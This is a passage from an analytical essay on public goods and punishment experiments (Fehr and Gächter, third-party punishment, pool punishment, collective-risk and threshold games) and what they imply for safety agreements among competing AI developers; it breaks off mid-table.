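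The option to punish raised the share of cooperative moves from 21% to 52% in the first version and from 43% to 60% in the second, but average earnings did not change significantly. Punishments made up only 6% to 8% of all moves. The players who punished most tended to earn the least, and in the first version the top five earners never punished. The most successful players responded to defection by defecting. Punishment typically did not restore cooperation, and in some pairs it set off a series of punishments that left both players with heavy losses.

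The finding is narrower than the title suggests. In a pair, withdrawing cooperation penalises only the other player, so players don't need to pay for a separate sanction. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against paying for sanctions in a larger group, where withdrawing cooperation also hurts members who cooperated. Its evidence on retaliation is more worrying, because members of a small group can often work out who penalised them.

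Dreber and colleagues also reviewed the group experiments published by then. In most of them, punishment lowered average earnings or left them about the same, and only one found an increase. The researchers acknowledged that longer games might produce different results.

### Do longer games pay off?

Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton suspected that earlier games had been too short for the gains from cooperation to outweigh the cost of punishing, according to *The benefits of punishment* (2008), a news report on their study. They tested this in a 50-round experiment, published as *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (2008).

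Bryner reports in *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests* that players earned a lot more with punishment than without it, at least in the 50-round game the study used. They also contributed more, and they had little need to punish once free riders knew that others were prepared to do so.

Earnings fell in the last round. National Geographic's *Why punishment is worth it in the end* describes players trying to get away with contributing less, or punishing others who could no longer retaliate. Gächter regards this as an artefact of the experiment, since real relationships seldom have a fixed end. His argument is weaker for AI developers, whose race might end with one company winning. But a known final round doesn't always reduce contributions. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, groups whose members stayed the same still contributed an average of 18.2 out of 20 in the final round.

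Engelmann and Nikiforakis add that the 50-round experiment restricted how members could punish, which they consider important. The result may not hold where people can retaliate freely.

Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) raise a different doubt, which is that losses from punishment can carry over from one round to the next. In their example, hunters punish one of their own for shirking in battle. Both the punishers and the punished are then weaker for the next day's hunt, so the group has less food and grows weaker still. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, by contrast, every member receives a fresh 20 tokens each round, however much it lost in the last. Members punish most in the early rounds, so if losses carried over, they could cancel the benefit of playing for longer. Rockenbach and Wolff note that if members avoid punishing for this reason, cooperation may collapse. Similarly, a company that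 loses money or time to a sanction has less to spend the following year.

### Talking helps more than stronger penalties

Alsobay and colleagues ran games of 1 to 30 rounds. Longer games made punishment more beneficial, but only if members could talk to each other through a chat window.

Communication was by far the best predictor of whether punishment would benefit the group. Alsobay and colleagues measured this by shuffling the values of one feature at a time and checking how much their model's prediction error rose. It rose by 60% for communication and 18% for the next most important feature. The researchers suggest that members who can talk agree on what each should give and how to treat those who give less, which would keep some members from being punished too much and others too little. The experiment shows that talking helps, but it doesn't test this explanation.

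The second most important feature was whether players' money started in the common fund, so that they had to withdraw it to keep it. This made punishment work better when players could withdraw any amount, but worse when they had to withdraw all or nothing. Punishment also worked better in games where players could pay to reward each other.

The cost and strength of punishment mattered least of all, which is surprising because deterrence theory depends on them. Each coin spent on punishment took between 1 and 4 coins from the target, and the difference hardly affected the forecasts. Alsobay and colleagues caution that their model may have picked up accidental patterns here. Even so, a group that has to choose between heavier penalties and regular conversation should probably start with conversation.

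Groups ranged from 2 to 20 members. Alsobay and colleagues discuss every feature that either noticeably improved their forecasts or had an effect in a consistent direction, and group size is not among them. This doesn't support the fear that punishment fails in larger groups, where members can more easily go unnoticed, but it doesn't rule that out, because they report no separate estimates for small and large groups.

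### What mistakes would cost

In Fehr and Gächter's experiment and in the 16-city study, members saw exactly what the others had given. Safety work is much harder to observe, and the experimental results allow a rough estimate of the effect of mistakes about who contributed. Suppose all four members of a fixed group give their full 20 tokens, but each has a 10% chance in any round of appearing to have given nothing. If the others respond with the 6.8 punishment points that such a member would normally receive, an innocent member loses about 22 of its 32 tokens, and the other three spend about 8 between them.

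These errors cost an average of 3 tokens per member per round. Full cooperation is worth only 12 more per member than no cooperation, so the errors remove a quarter of the gain even if nobody retaliates in anger. If members become more lenient to avoid these losses, they also make free riding safer.

The 16-city study suggests that the indirect damage could be larger. Each extra punishment point that group members assigned to people who gave less than they did was associated with an increase of about 0.5 tokens in the group's average contribution in later rounds. Each extra point assigned to people who gave as much or more was associated with a decrease of 2.2 tokens, or 1.3 after allowing for differences between cities. These figures don't cleanly measure cause and effect, because groups in trouble may punish cooperators more. Mistaken punishment may also cause less bitterness than spiteful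 punishment if everyone knows that mistakes happen.

### Who does the punishing?

Members of these groups have an incentive to let others do the punishing, which is called second-order free riding. In Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups, when a punished member gave 4.6 more tokens in the next round, each of the other three members earned an extra 1.8 tokens, whether or not they had punished. In groups whose membership changed, the benefit went to strangers instead of the member who had paid to punish.

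Punishing alone was also expensive there, because the cost per point rose as a member assigned more points. Three members who split seven points as evenly as possible paid 8 tokens in total, while one member who assigned all seven paid 16.

Yet enough people punished to make free riding unprofitable. In Boston, members, including those who spent nothing, spent an average of 2.74 tokens on punishing someone who had given 11 to 20 tokens less than they had. Each token spent took three from the free rider, so the average punishment took about 8. Withholding all 20 tokens gained a member 12, so average punishments from two of the other three members outweighed the gain, even if the third never punished. The burden was still uneven, since high contributors did most of the punishing in Fehr and Gächter's groups.

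People seem willing to punish even when it can't influence how others behave. In *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation*, players learned about punishments only after a delay, so nobody could punish to teach the target a lesson or set an example for the others. If those were their reasons for punishing, they should have punished less, but they punished slightly more, and earnings also rose slightly. This fits anger better than calculation, and it means that some people will pay to punish without being rewarded or pressured to do so. Companies may be less willing than angry students to spend money on punishment that brings them no return.

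The closest evidence, from Alsobay and colleagues, suggests that letting members see who avoids the cost of punishing may make punishment less effective. In models where members also punish those who fail to punish, this visibility helps. In some of Alsobay and colleagues' games, members could see everyone's earnings and the punishments each had received. Longer games with communication improved the results of punishment less in these games than in those where this information was hidden. Alsobay and colleagues suggest two possible reasons but cannot separate them with their data. Members may become less willing to punish when they see that those who don't are earning more, or they may fear that a target will identify them and retaliate.

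## Do outsiders punish, and do groups set up their own enforcers?

Outsiders have less reason than group members to pay to punish a free rider, because free riding usually costs the members money and costs outsiders nothing. In laboratory experiments, many people still pay to punish someone who mistreated a stranger, but they spend much less than victims do. In public places, most bystanders do nothing. Groups can set up an enforcer in advance instead of relying on outsiders, if members agree to fund a body that can also penalise them.

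### Paying to punish on a stranger's behalf

*Third-party punishment and social norms* (Fehr and Fischbacher, 2004) added an observer to two standard games. In the first, one student received 100 points and could give up to 50 of them to a second student, who had none. The observer had 50 points, and each point the observer spent on punishment reduced the first student's earnings by 3. The students played once and anonymously, so an observer who cared only about money would never punish.

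Almost two-thirds of the observers punished an unequal division, and they spent more points when the first student gave less. They spent an average of 14 points punishing a first student who gave nothing. That student lost 42 points and kept 58, slightly more than the 50 they would have kept after an equal split.

The second game has the same structure as the safety game. Two students each received 10 points and either kept them (defected) or gave them all to the other (cooperated), in which case the experimenters tripled them. Each student ended up with 30 points if both cooperated and 10 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 40 and the other got 0. Defecting therefore earned a student 10 more points than cooperating, whatever the other did.

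In the first version, 46% of observers punished a student who had defected against a cooperator. On average, including those who spent nothing, observers took about 10 points from the defector, almost exactly the gain from defecting. When both students had defected, only 21% of observers punished them, and the penalties were small.

### Are outsiders' penalties large enough?

Fehr and Fischbacher then compared outsiders with the people directly involved. Another 94 students played the same game in pairs. In one condition, each could then punish their own partner, and in the other, a member of another pair. Two players could not trade favours by punishing each other's partners. The last column of the table shows the 10 points gained by defecting minus the extra penalty that defectors received compared with cooperators.

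| Who can punish | Share that punish a defector | Defector's average loss | Cooperator's average loss | Net gain from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own partner | 67% | 25.2 | 2.0 | −13.2 |
| Outsider, if the partner cooperated | 59% | 9.3 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Outsider, if the partner also defected | 33% | 4.3 | 2.1 | 7.8 |

When one player defected and the other cooperated, outsiders punished the defector nearly as often as partners did, but spent little more than a third as much. A single outsider's punishment, unlike a partner's, was not enough to make defection unprofitable.

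Two outsiders would be enough if each spent as much as one did alone. Fehr and Fischbacher think real breaches often have more than one observer, and conclude that third parties are probably powerful enforcers. But each observer in their experiment knew that nobody else could punish that player. With several observers, each might leave the punishment to the others, as in the earlier four-developer example.

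The bottom row is more worrying for a race. Outsiders seem to consider defection less serious if the other side has defected too, and five outsiders would have to punish it to make it unprofitable. If developers react the same way, third parties will be least willing to punish when several members have already broken the agreement.

Outsiders who had cooperated in their own pair spent nearly twice as much on punishing defectors as outsiders who had defected (3.65 points versus 1.93), though the difference was only marginally significant. Still, 40% of the outsiders who had defected paid to punish someone else for defecting against a cooperator.

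### Do observers punish when they have other options?

*Do humans really punish altruistically?* (Pedersen, Kurzban and McCullough, 2013) argues that the standard experiment exaggerates third-party punishment. An observer's only task is to decide whether to punish, so any mistake or wish to please the experimenter shows up as punishment. Observers also state in advance how much they would punish each possible offer, which may suggest that their answers should vary and requires them to predict their anger instead of feeling it. Finally, the victim sees the result, so an observer may punish to make a good impression.

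The researchers designed a game without these features and ran it with 315 students. In the first round, everyone had $5, and one player took either $4 or nothing from another. The student was either the victim or a witness, while a computer secretly played the other roles. In the second round, everyone received another $5, and the student could give money to the player who had chosen whether to take the $4, do nothing, or pay to remove some of that player's money. Removing money cost a quarter of the amount removed. The other player from the first round could not see what the student did.

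A student could pay $1 to impose a $4 penalty, enough to cancel the other player's gain from taking $4. Among victims, 13 of 61 (21%) punished at least that much, but only 2 of 65 witnesses (3%) did. Another nine witnesses paid for smaller penalties. Victims were angry, while witnesses mostly envied the $9 that the other player now had.

Pedersen and colleagues also asked other people to imagine the same situation. In an online sample, 16% of those who imagined being witnesses said they would remove at least $4. This suggests that people overestimate how much they would punish on a stranger's behalf. In a student sample, however, only 6% of those imagining this role predicted such a large penalty.

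The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which change reduced punishment. It may also have discouraged punishment in general, since only about a third of the victims punished. Pedersen and colleagues accept that third parties punish in some circumstances. They cite *Audience effects on moralistic punishment*, by Kurzban, DeScioli and O'Brien, as evidence that observers punish significantly less when they are sure nobody will see their decision.

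The dispute is mainly about altruism, which an agreement among developers doesn't require. Krasnow and colleagues (2016) propose that people punish offences against others to protect their own interests. A developer that sees a rival cheat a partner may reasonably fear being cheated next. Both experiments above tried to exclude such motives, so they may understate how much third parties punish when they expect to deal with the offender again.

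Self-interest also makes third parties less impartial. In *Self-serving reward and punishment*, Chen, Lian and Zheng (2023) gave observers interests that either aligned or conflicted with those of the person they were judging. The observers' punishments then departed from what people considered legitimate.

### Bystanders and the fear of retaliation

Observers in a laboratory are safe from the people they punish. *Norm enforcement in the city* (Balafoutas and Nikiforakis, 2012) tested what bystanders do without that safety. In the main subway station in Athens, experimenters staged 300 rule violations among passengers who did not know they were in an experiment. In half the cases, an experimenter stood on the left side of an escalator, blocking people who wanted to walk up, and ignored the first request to move, so passengers had to insist. In the other half, an experimenter dropped a piece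 of paper or a plastic bottle in a corridor.

Bystanders enforced the rule in only 35 cases, or 11.7%. They objected to 19.3% of the escalator violations but only 4% of the littering, although more people in a survey said littering bothered them. They mainly held back because they feared how the violator would respond, and they thought a litterer was more likely to retaliate.

The low figure is probably not peculiar to Athens. In data from the 16-city experiment, Balafoutas and Nikiforakis found that 89% of the Athens students had punished someone, about the same as in Nottingham. Those students were anonymous members of the group, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of being a bystander. But it does show that a high rate of punishment in the laboratory is a poor predictor of what people will do in the street.

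Retaliation also discourages group members from punishing. Balafoutas and Nikiforakis cite two laboratory experiments. In one, the share of participants who punished fell from 90% to 69% when the target could retaliate. In the other, it fell from 81% to 64% when a penalty could start a long feud. Most participants still punished, perhaps because they could lose only the money they had earned in the laboratory.

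More serious offences may not provoke more punishment. Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Bettina Rockenbach later compared bystanders' reactions to someone who dropped a coffee cup and someone who dropped a bag of rubbish. Bystanders did not respond more strongly to the bag, according to the science news service idw. NYU Abu Dhabi's *Littering Experiment Challenges Popular Theory on Bystander Intervention* reports that most people were more upset by the bag and thought it deserved a harsher penalty, but were also more afraid that the person who dropped it would retaliate. Nikiforakis suggests that this may be why societies created governments and police.

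The British Psychological Society describes an international field experiment in which bystanders sometimes confronted people who littered, but seldom did so in run-down places. This fits the laboratory finding that outsiders punish defection less when the other player has also defected.

### Does punishing earn trust?

A third party might make up for what it loses by punishing if others trust it more afterwards. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, explain how this could work. Someone who gains from honest dealing may also gain more from deterring cheats, for example because the victims return the favour. An honest person then loses less on balance by punishing than a dishonest person would, so others can take punishing as a sign of honesty.

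An online experiment tested this with about 400 pairs of players in each condition. One player first had the chance to punish a selfish stranger, help a stranger, or do both. The other player saw what the first had done and decided how much money to entrust to them. The experimenters tripled this money, and the first player chose how much to return. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between players who punished or helped and those who did not.

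| First player's action | Options available | Extra money entrusted | Extra money returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punished | Punishing only | 16 | 8 |
| Punished | Punishing and helping | 4 | −0.3 |
| Helped | Helping only | 39 | 25 |
| Helped | Punishing and helping | 37 | 22 |

When players could only punish, those who did so were trusted more and returned more to those who trusted them. When players could also help, the share who punished fell from 41% to 30%, and punishing earned little trust and no longer predicted who would return more.

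Helpers also fared better than punishers in later experiments. In *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*, people spent more on both helping and punishing when someone was watching, but helping rose by more, and others preferred helpers as partners. In *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, Engeler and Raihani (2024) found that people seemed more trustworthy if they helped without first checking the cost, but not if they punished without checking.

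Third parties who do nothing can lose trust, however. In *Why we don't always punish*, 73% of participants would choose a partner who had accepted unfair treatment as a victim, but only 45% would choose one who had accepted it on someone else's behalf. Third parties who punished also earned more trust than victims who punished. The most popular partners were third parties who compensated the victim instead of punishing.

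The reputational reward therefore seems real but too small to rely on. NYU Abu Dhabi's *The Unexpected Outcomes of Direct and Indirect Punishment* reports a separate field study in which people who directly confronted someone for breaking a social norm got no reward from others, so the reward may be even smaller outside the laboratory. An AI developer can also show good faith by publishing safety research or sharing findings with the developer that was cheated. If observers judge companies as they judge people, either would earn it more trust than penalising the developer that cheated.

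### What happens when enforcers are paid

*Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (Alam and Rai, 2025) found that paying third parties to punish, as a remedy for their punishing too little, can backfire. In the study's game, one player received $20 and either kept it all or split it equally with a second player. A third player could then take $5 or $10 from the first. In some conditions, the third player received a bonus for doing so, and the first player knew this.

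In a one-round experiment with 950 people, players shared less often when they faced a paid punisher than when they faced none. Unpaid punishers made no difference. In a second experiment with 12 rounds, sharing fell as soon as players met a paid punisher, before anyone had received a penalty.

Paid punishers were harsher towards selfish players, but also towards fair ones.

| | Unpaid punishers | Paid punishers |
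|---|---|---|
| Punished a player who kept everything | 51% | 72% |
| Punished a player who shared equally | 8% | 23% |
| Difference | 43 points | 49 points |

The bottom row measures the incentive to share, which was slightly stronger with paid punishers, yet sharing fell. Alam and Rai think that people normally learn from a penalty what others expect of them, and that payment obscures this because the punisher may just want the money. Players then can't be sure that good behaviour will protect them.

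In a third experiment, a computer always took $10 from players who kept everything and never penalised those who shared, so sharing cost players nothing. Those who thought they faced a paid punisher gradually shared more with experience, but in all eight rounds they shared less than those who thought the punisher was unpaid.

A rule that punishers could act only against someone who had kept everything worked much better. Once players knew about the rule, paying punishers no longer did any damage. For AI, this supports restricting enforcers to confirmed breaches, especially where an enforcer would profit from a rival's penalty. The experiments are weaker evidence against paying an outside inspector a fixed fee, because the bonus they tested depended on punishing someone.

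People don't seem to foresee the problem. Alam and Rai let 399 people in the second player's position choose their punisher and told them to maximise their own earnings. Of these, 42.5% chose a paid punisher, 24.5% chose an unpaid one and 33% chose none. By favouring paid punishers with severe penalties, they earned about 20% less than they would have with no punisher.

### Will people join a group that can punish them?

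In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach had participants choose repeatedly between a group whose members could sanction each other and a group without sanctions. Most initially chose the group without sanctions. Over time, almost everyone moved to the group with sanctions, where members contributed nearly all their money. Contributions in the other group collapsed, so its remaining members had nobody to free-ride on.

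A developer that stays out of an agreement is better off, because it still benefits from the safety work of those inside. Michael Kosfeld, Akira Okada and Arno Riedl studied partial membership in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (2009). Players first said whether they would join a body that penalised members for contributing less than the full amount. The body was set up only if all those willing to join then agreed to it. Players who stayed out could contribute nothing and still share the benefits.

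Players often refused to form such a body unless everyone joined, although in theory some should be willing to go ahead without the rest as long as they gain from it. Most of the bodies that did form included the whole group. In the safety game, if each unit of spending returns 0.6 to every developer, A and B each net 2 by binding themselves while C stays out, but C gets 12. A and B may refuse because they would rather give up the 2 than hand a rival 12, particularly if the 12 would help C win a race.

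In *Self-Organization for Collective Action* (2014), Thomas Markussen, Louis Putterman and Jean-Robert Tyran let groups vote for formal fines, peer punishment or no sanctions. Most groups chose formal fines when these were cheap to run and large enough to deter free riding. When formal fines were more expensive to run, most groups preferred peer punishment. Peer punishment and fines too small to deter a selfish player both seemed to work better in groups that had voted for them.

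### Paying for a police force

In theory, second-order free riders are the main threat to a common fund. *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012) tested this with 20 groups of five. In each round, participants could stay out and receive €0.40, or take part and choose whether to put €0.50 into a pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 3.1 and divided it among everyone who took part.

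Six groups had pool punishment, six had peer punishment, and eight had both. With pool punishment, participants could pay €0.50 in advance for a "police" force, which fined each free rider €1 for every participant who had paid. With peer punishment, participants first saw the contributions and could then pay €0.50 per free rider to fine that person €1. Only free riders faced fines in the first ten rounds of the main game. In the last fifteen, participants who contributed to the pot but did not pay for punishment faced the same fines.

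In groups with only the police, few people paid for it at first. Once non-payers faced fines, most people paid and free riding fell, but average earnings also fell by about a third. Staying out did not become noticeably more common. In groups with both systems, a majority of members paid for the police in 87.5% of the last ten rounds, and peer punishment almost disappeared.

The word "prefer" in the paper's title is therefore a little misleading. Before non-payers faced fines, participants with both options used the police only slightly more than peer punishment. Once they did, a member who stopped paying for the police while the other four continued would save €0.50 and lose €4. Traulsen and colleagues describe the members as trapping each other, since all five would have been better off if they had stopped paying together and kept contributing.

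The police were also far stronger than they needed to be. A free rider kept €0.50 but gave up the €0.31 they would have got back by contributing it, so free riding gained them only €0.19. A single €1 fine would have outweighed that gain, but a free rider faced four such fines if everyone paid for the police.

| If everyone contributes to the pot and | Each member earns per round |
|---|---|
| nobody pays for punishment | €1.05 |
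| the group splits the cost of one police fee | €0.95 |
| everybody pays the police fee | €0.55 |

Participants in the experiment could not split one fee. Traulsen and colleagues deliberately used a costly system from an earlier mathematical model to test whether people would accept lower earnings for stability. The results suggest that fining non-payers can keep a fund going even when the fund costs its members much more than necessary. AI developers who set up such a fund should fix its budget in advance by calculating the penalty needed to deter a breach.

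Staying out also differed from a developer's refusal to join, because participants who stayed out gave up their share of the pot, while a developer would give up no such share. When everyone else paid for the police, participants who stayed out earned only €0.15 less than those who took part.

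## Do the experimental results carry over to companies in an AI race?

Most players in these experiments were individuals with equal amounts of money, who saw what the others had given and knew what a penalty would cost. AI developers are a few companies of unequal strength that compete for a prize and share the risk of a disaster. Most of these differences probably make cooperation harder. The shared risk is an exception, because it can keep a group cooperating without punishment if the members know what they must do to stay safe.

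### A disaster that strikes everyone

In a standard public goods game, a group whose members contribute nothing keeps all its money. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) tested a game in which such a group could lose its money. Six players each received €40, and in each of ten rounds they could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they had left. If it didn't, they lost their remaining money with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, which they knew in advance.

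A player who pays a fair share of €20 keeps the other €20 if everyone else does the same. If nobody pays, a player keeps €36 on average when the risk of loss is 10%, €20 when it is 50% and €4 when it is 90%. At 90%, free-riding on five others who pay their shares is also a mistake, because the fund falls €20 short and the free rider has only a one in ten chance of keeping the €40.

In theory, then, a group facing a 90% risk doesn't need anyone to punish free riders. But when *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated the experiment, only about half of these groups reached the target. Paying is worthwhile only if the others pay too, and a player who doubts they will can save money by stopping early.

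Communication seems to reduce this doubt. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* tested a minimal form of communication in groups of 3, 7 and 11 and found that it helped, as the title indicates. Similarly, Alsobay and colleagues found that punishment works better when group members can talk.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment in which 400 students played a game in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid each of the ten members €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost about €15. Before buying, members proposed a group target and pledged an individual amount, but neither was binding.

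Some groups knew they needed exactly 150 chips. Others knew only that they needed between 100 and 200, and a spin of a wheel set the number afterwards. In half the groups, the wheel also set the size of the loss, between €10 and €20.

| What the group didn't know | Average proposal (chips) | Average pledged by the group | Average bought | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
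| Size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the threshold ruined cooperation, while uncertainty about the size of the loss did not harm it. A known threshold gives each member a reason to contribute if the others do. If the group needs 150 chips and each of the other members buys 15, a member that buys none triggers the disaster and ends up €9.75 worse off than if it had bought 15. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett argues that treaties to avoid a known catastrophe can work for the same reason, without further enforcement.

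If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, each chip beyond the hundredth lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to each member, and the chip also pays each member the usual €0.05. The group has used up its cheap chips by then, so a member pays €1 for a chip worth €0.20 to itself and €2 to the group as a whole. This is a public goods game again, and each member does better by letting others buy the chips.

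Students were also less likely to keep their pledges when they didn't know the threshold. With a known threshold, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. With an unknown threshold, 82% bought fewer than they had pledged, and 75% did when the size of the loss was also unknown. Yet students in these two groups had pledged slightly more on average than those who knew the threshold. A generous pledge from an AI developer may therefore be weak evidence of what it will do.

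A single defector can make a group fail even when its members know the threshold. In each of the two groups that failed despite knowing the threshold, one member bought far fewer chips than they had pledged.

*Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports that all groups succeeded when they knew the threshold, and that groups did especially badly when they didn't even know how likely each possible threshold was. AI developers are probably in this last position, since nobody knows what level of capability would be catastrophic or can reliably estimate the probabilities. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, by contrast, both developers can see the safety threshold. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews the experiments and finds that there is still more cooperation with an uncertain threshold than with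 none.

A bigger disaster might also restore cooperation. At the prices in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, buying chips beyond the hundredth would be worthwhile for each member, even with an uncertain threshold, if the loss were above €95 instead of the €15 they used. An AI catastrophe could easily be that large relative to the cost of avoiding it. But a company can't lose more than everything it has, so it may ignore most of the harm to everyone else.

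Barrett and Dannenberg recommend giving countries another reason to comply, such as trade restrictions on those that stay out of a treaty. For AI developers, the equivalent would be a targeted sanction. Players can't punish each other in either Barrett and Dannenberg's game or Milinski and colleagues' game, so neither tests such a sanction. *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future* adds punishment to a game with a threshold, but a group that contributes too little ends the game only for later groups, so the disaster doesn't threaten the players who decide whether to punish.

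### Small groups, low costs and high perceived risk

*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) applies a similar game to AI researchers who decide whether to follow ethical guidelines. A researcher who follows them gives up a fraction *c* of what they have. If too few members of a researcher's group follow the guidelines, there is a probability *r* that everyone in the group loses a fraction *m* of what they have. Researchers tend to copy others who do better.

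Following the guidelines helps a researcher only if it tips the group over the threshold. If *P* is the chance that the group would otherwise be exactly one member short, following them is worthwhile when

*P* × *r* × *m* > *c*.

Suppose that half of all researchers follow the guidelines and that a group succeeds if at least half its members do. *P* is then 37.5% in a group of four but only about 18% in a group of twenty. If the expected loss from failure, *rm*, is half of what a researcher has, following the guidelines in the group of four is worthwhile as long as it costs no more than about 19% of what the researcher has. In the group of twenty, the limit is about 9%.

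This is why LaCroix and Mohseni favour small groups, low costs and high perceived risk. They also recommend voluntary membership, which lets those willing to cooperate find each other, and warn against combining many demands in one agreement. They describe their results as tentative hypotheses that need experimental evidence.

The experiments support some of this advice. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, members of groups that didn't know the threshold often bought only the cheap chips, which suggests that low costs help cooperation. Group size seems to matter less than knowing the threshold, since groups of ten that knew it nearly always succeeded.

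The advice on small groups does not justify dividing AI developers into smaller agreements. In the model, failure hurts only the group that failed, so dividing researchers into smaller groups gives each of them more influence over their own fate. But a catastrophe caused by one leading developer would hurt the others whichever agreement they had joined, so dividing six developers into two agreements of three would not give any of them more influence over its own fate. Having few leading developers does help, but an agreement cannot arrange that.

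LaCroix and Mohseni also suggest that overstating the danger may do less harm than understating it. That advice seems risky for an agreement among companies, which have their own experts and may stop believing warnings that turn out to be exaggerated. Barrett and Dannenberg's results suggest that work on locating the danger would help more.

### Organisations instead of individuals

A company's managers may be as angry at a free rider as the students in the experiments were, but they have to justify the cost of a sanction to a board and investors. That probably discourages both spiteful punishment and punishment of free riders.

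*Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game* (Milinski, 2015) took a small step towards testing organisations by dividing 18 players into six "countries" of three, which played the collective-risk game. In game theory, an extortionate strategy makes it worthwhile for others to cooperate but takes more than an equal share of the benefit. If companies behaved in the same way, some members of an agreement would do as little as they could get away with, and the rest would make up the difference because letting the agreement fail would be worse for them. The agreement might still reach its goal, but most people would not call its terms fair.

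Three students in a laboratory still have little in common with a company of several thousand employees. They don't answer to shareholders, their careers aren't at stake, and they can't hire lawyers to argue that they kept the agreement.

### Unequal strength

*Resource heterogeneity* also tested inequality, giving six players starting amounts of €20, €30, €40, €40, €50 and €60. If each had paid €20 towards the €120 target, the poorest would have had nothing left, while the richest would have kept €40. The paper found that the players did not share the effort justly. *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, another study of the collective-risk game, found that poorer players contributed disproportionately.

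For AI developers, this would mean that the smaller ones bear more than their share of the cost of safety. A small developer would then have a good reason to leave the agreement, especially if the leader spends its savings on getting further ahead.

The collective-risk game has no punishment stage, so it can't show whether weak players would sanction a strong one. In most punishment experiments, everyone has the same power to punish, and a token does the same damage whoever spends it. In the safety game, a larger developer is harder to deter. In the earlier three-developer example, B and C each gave up 1 to take 3 from A, so A lost 6, more than the 5 it gained by withholding 10 units. If A is twice as large and withholds the 20 units it owes, it gains 10, and B and C would each have to give up more than 1.67 to outweigh that gain. They might also depend on A for computing power or customers,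 in which case they would lose even more by punishing it.

Inequality helped when A, B and C exchanged incident reports, but in that case each developer was stronger than one partner and weaker than the other. Inequality may not help when one developer leads all the others.

### Breaches that are hard to see

A penalty deters only if a rule-breaker expects to be caught. According to *Strike one hundred to educate one*, a central authority's fine deters only if the fine times the chance of being caught exceeds the net gain from withholding. A developer that gains 5 by withholding its safety spending would be deterred by a penalty of 6 if it were sure to be caught. If the other developers notice only half of all breaches, the penalty has to be more than 10.

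Higher penalties also make mistaken punishment more harmful. One safeguard is to punish a member only if several members agree that it is deserved. *Consensual punishment does not promote cooperation in the six-person prisoner's dilemma game* tested this in groups whose members received unreliable information about who had contributed. Each player either kept 20 units or gave them all to the group, and each unit given returned 0.4 units to every member. Punishment by consensus did not increase cooperation.

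One possible reason is that everyone saw the same information. A vote filters out errors only if the voters have different evidence. If all the members see the same false report, they may all vote to punish the same innocent player. AI developers that rely on a single inspector could have this problem too, and a second inspector would help them more than a second vote.

The laboratory result may be too pessimistic about developers, because the players faced each other in a series of one-round games and had little chance to investigate a disputed report. In an AI race, an accused developer could open its records, and an inspector could return. But an investigation takes time, and the developer may keep its advantage until it ends.

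### Penalties with no fixed price

Students in punishment experiments usually know how much they will pay to punish someone and how much that person will lose. A developer that refuses to work with a rival can only guess how much business each of them will lose, and the rival might sue or retaliate in some other way.

The Athens subway experiment comes closer to these conditions, because bystanders could not know how a rule-breaker would react. Few of them enforced the rules. Companies have more protection than a passenger on an escalator, but they also have more to lose.

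Uncertainty about how much a penalty will hurt the rule-breaker may matter less. Barrett and Dannenberg's groups cooperated just as well when they knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. The comparison with penalties is loose because the loss in their game was automatic and nobody had to pay to impose it. Still, the result suggests that an agreement can leave the size of a penalty somewhat uncertain if it makes clear what triggers the penalty and limits the burden on those who impose it.

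### A prize for the winner

Public goods experiments usually last a set number of rounds, and no player can win outright and escape punishment, as the winner of an AI race might.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reviews earlier experiments on contests. People often take more risks when doing so improves their relative position, when they are unlikely to win, or when the winner takes most of the prize, although this depends on the details of the contest.

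In their own experiment, online participants ran two competing companies. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and also earned more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split them.

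Only the winner risked a setback, which would wipe out all its earnings. The probability of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, reaching 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game, if every choice had been unsafe.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two hypotheses: that participants would make fewer unsafe choices at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict how they played. An analysis of 338 participants supported neither hypothesis. The researchers later added a version with a maximum risk of 10%, in which participants chose unsafe development more often than at 60% or 90%.

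The payoffs may explain why 60% and 90% made no difference. The table gives a player's expected points in a race of nine rounds, the average length under these rules.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | One unsafe round against a rival that is always safe | Both always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 7 |

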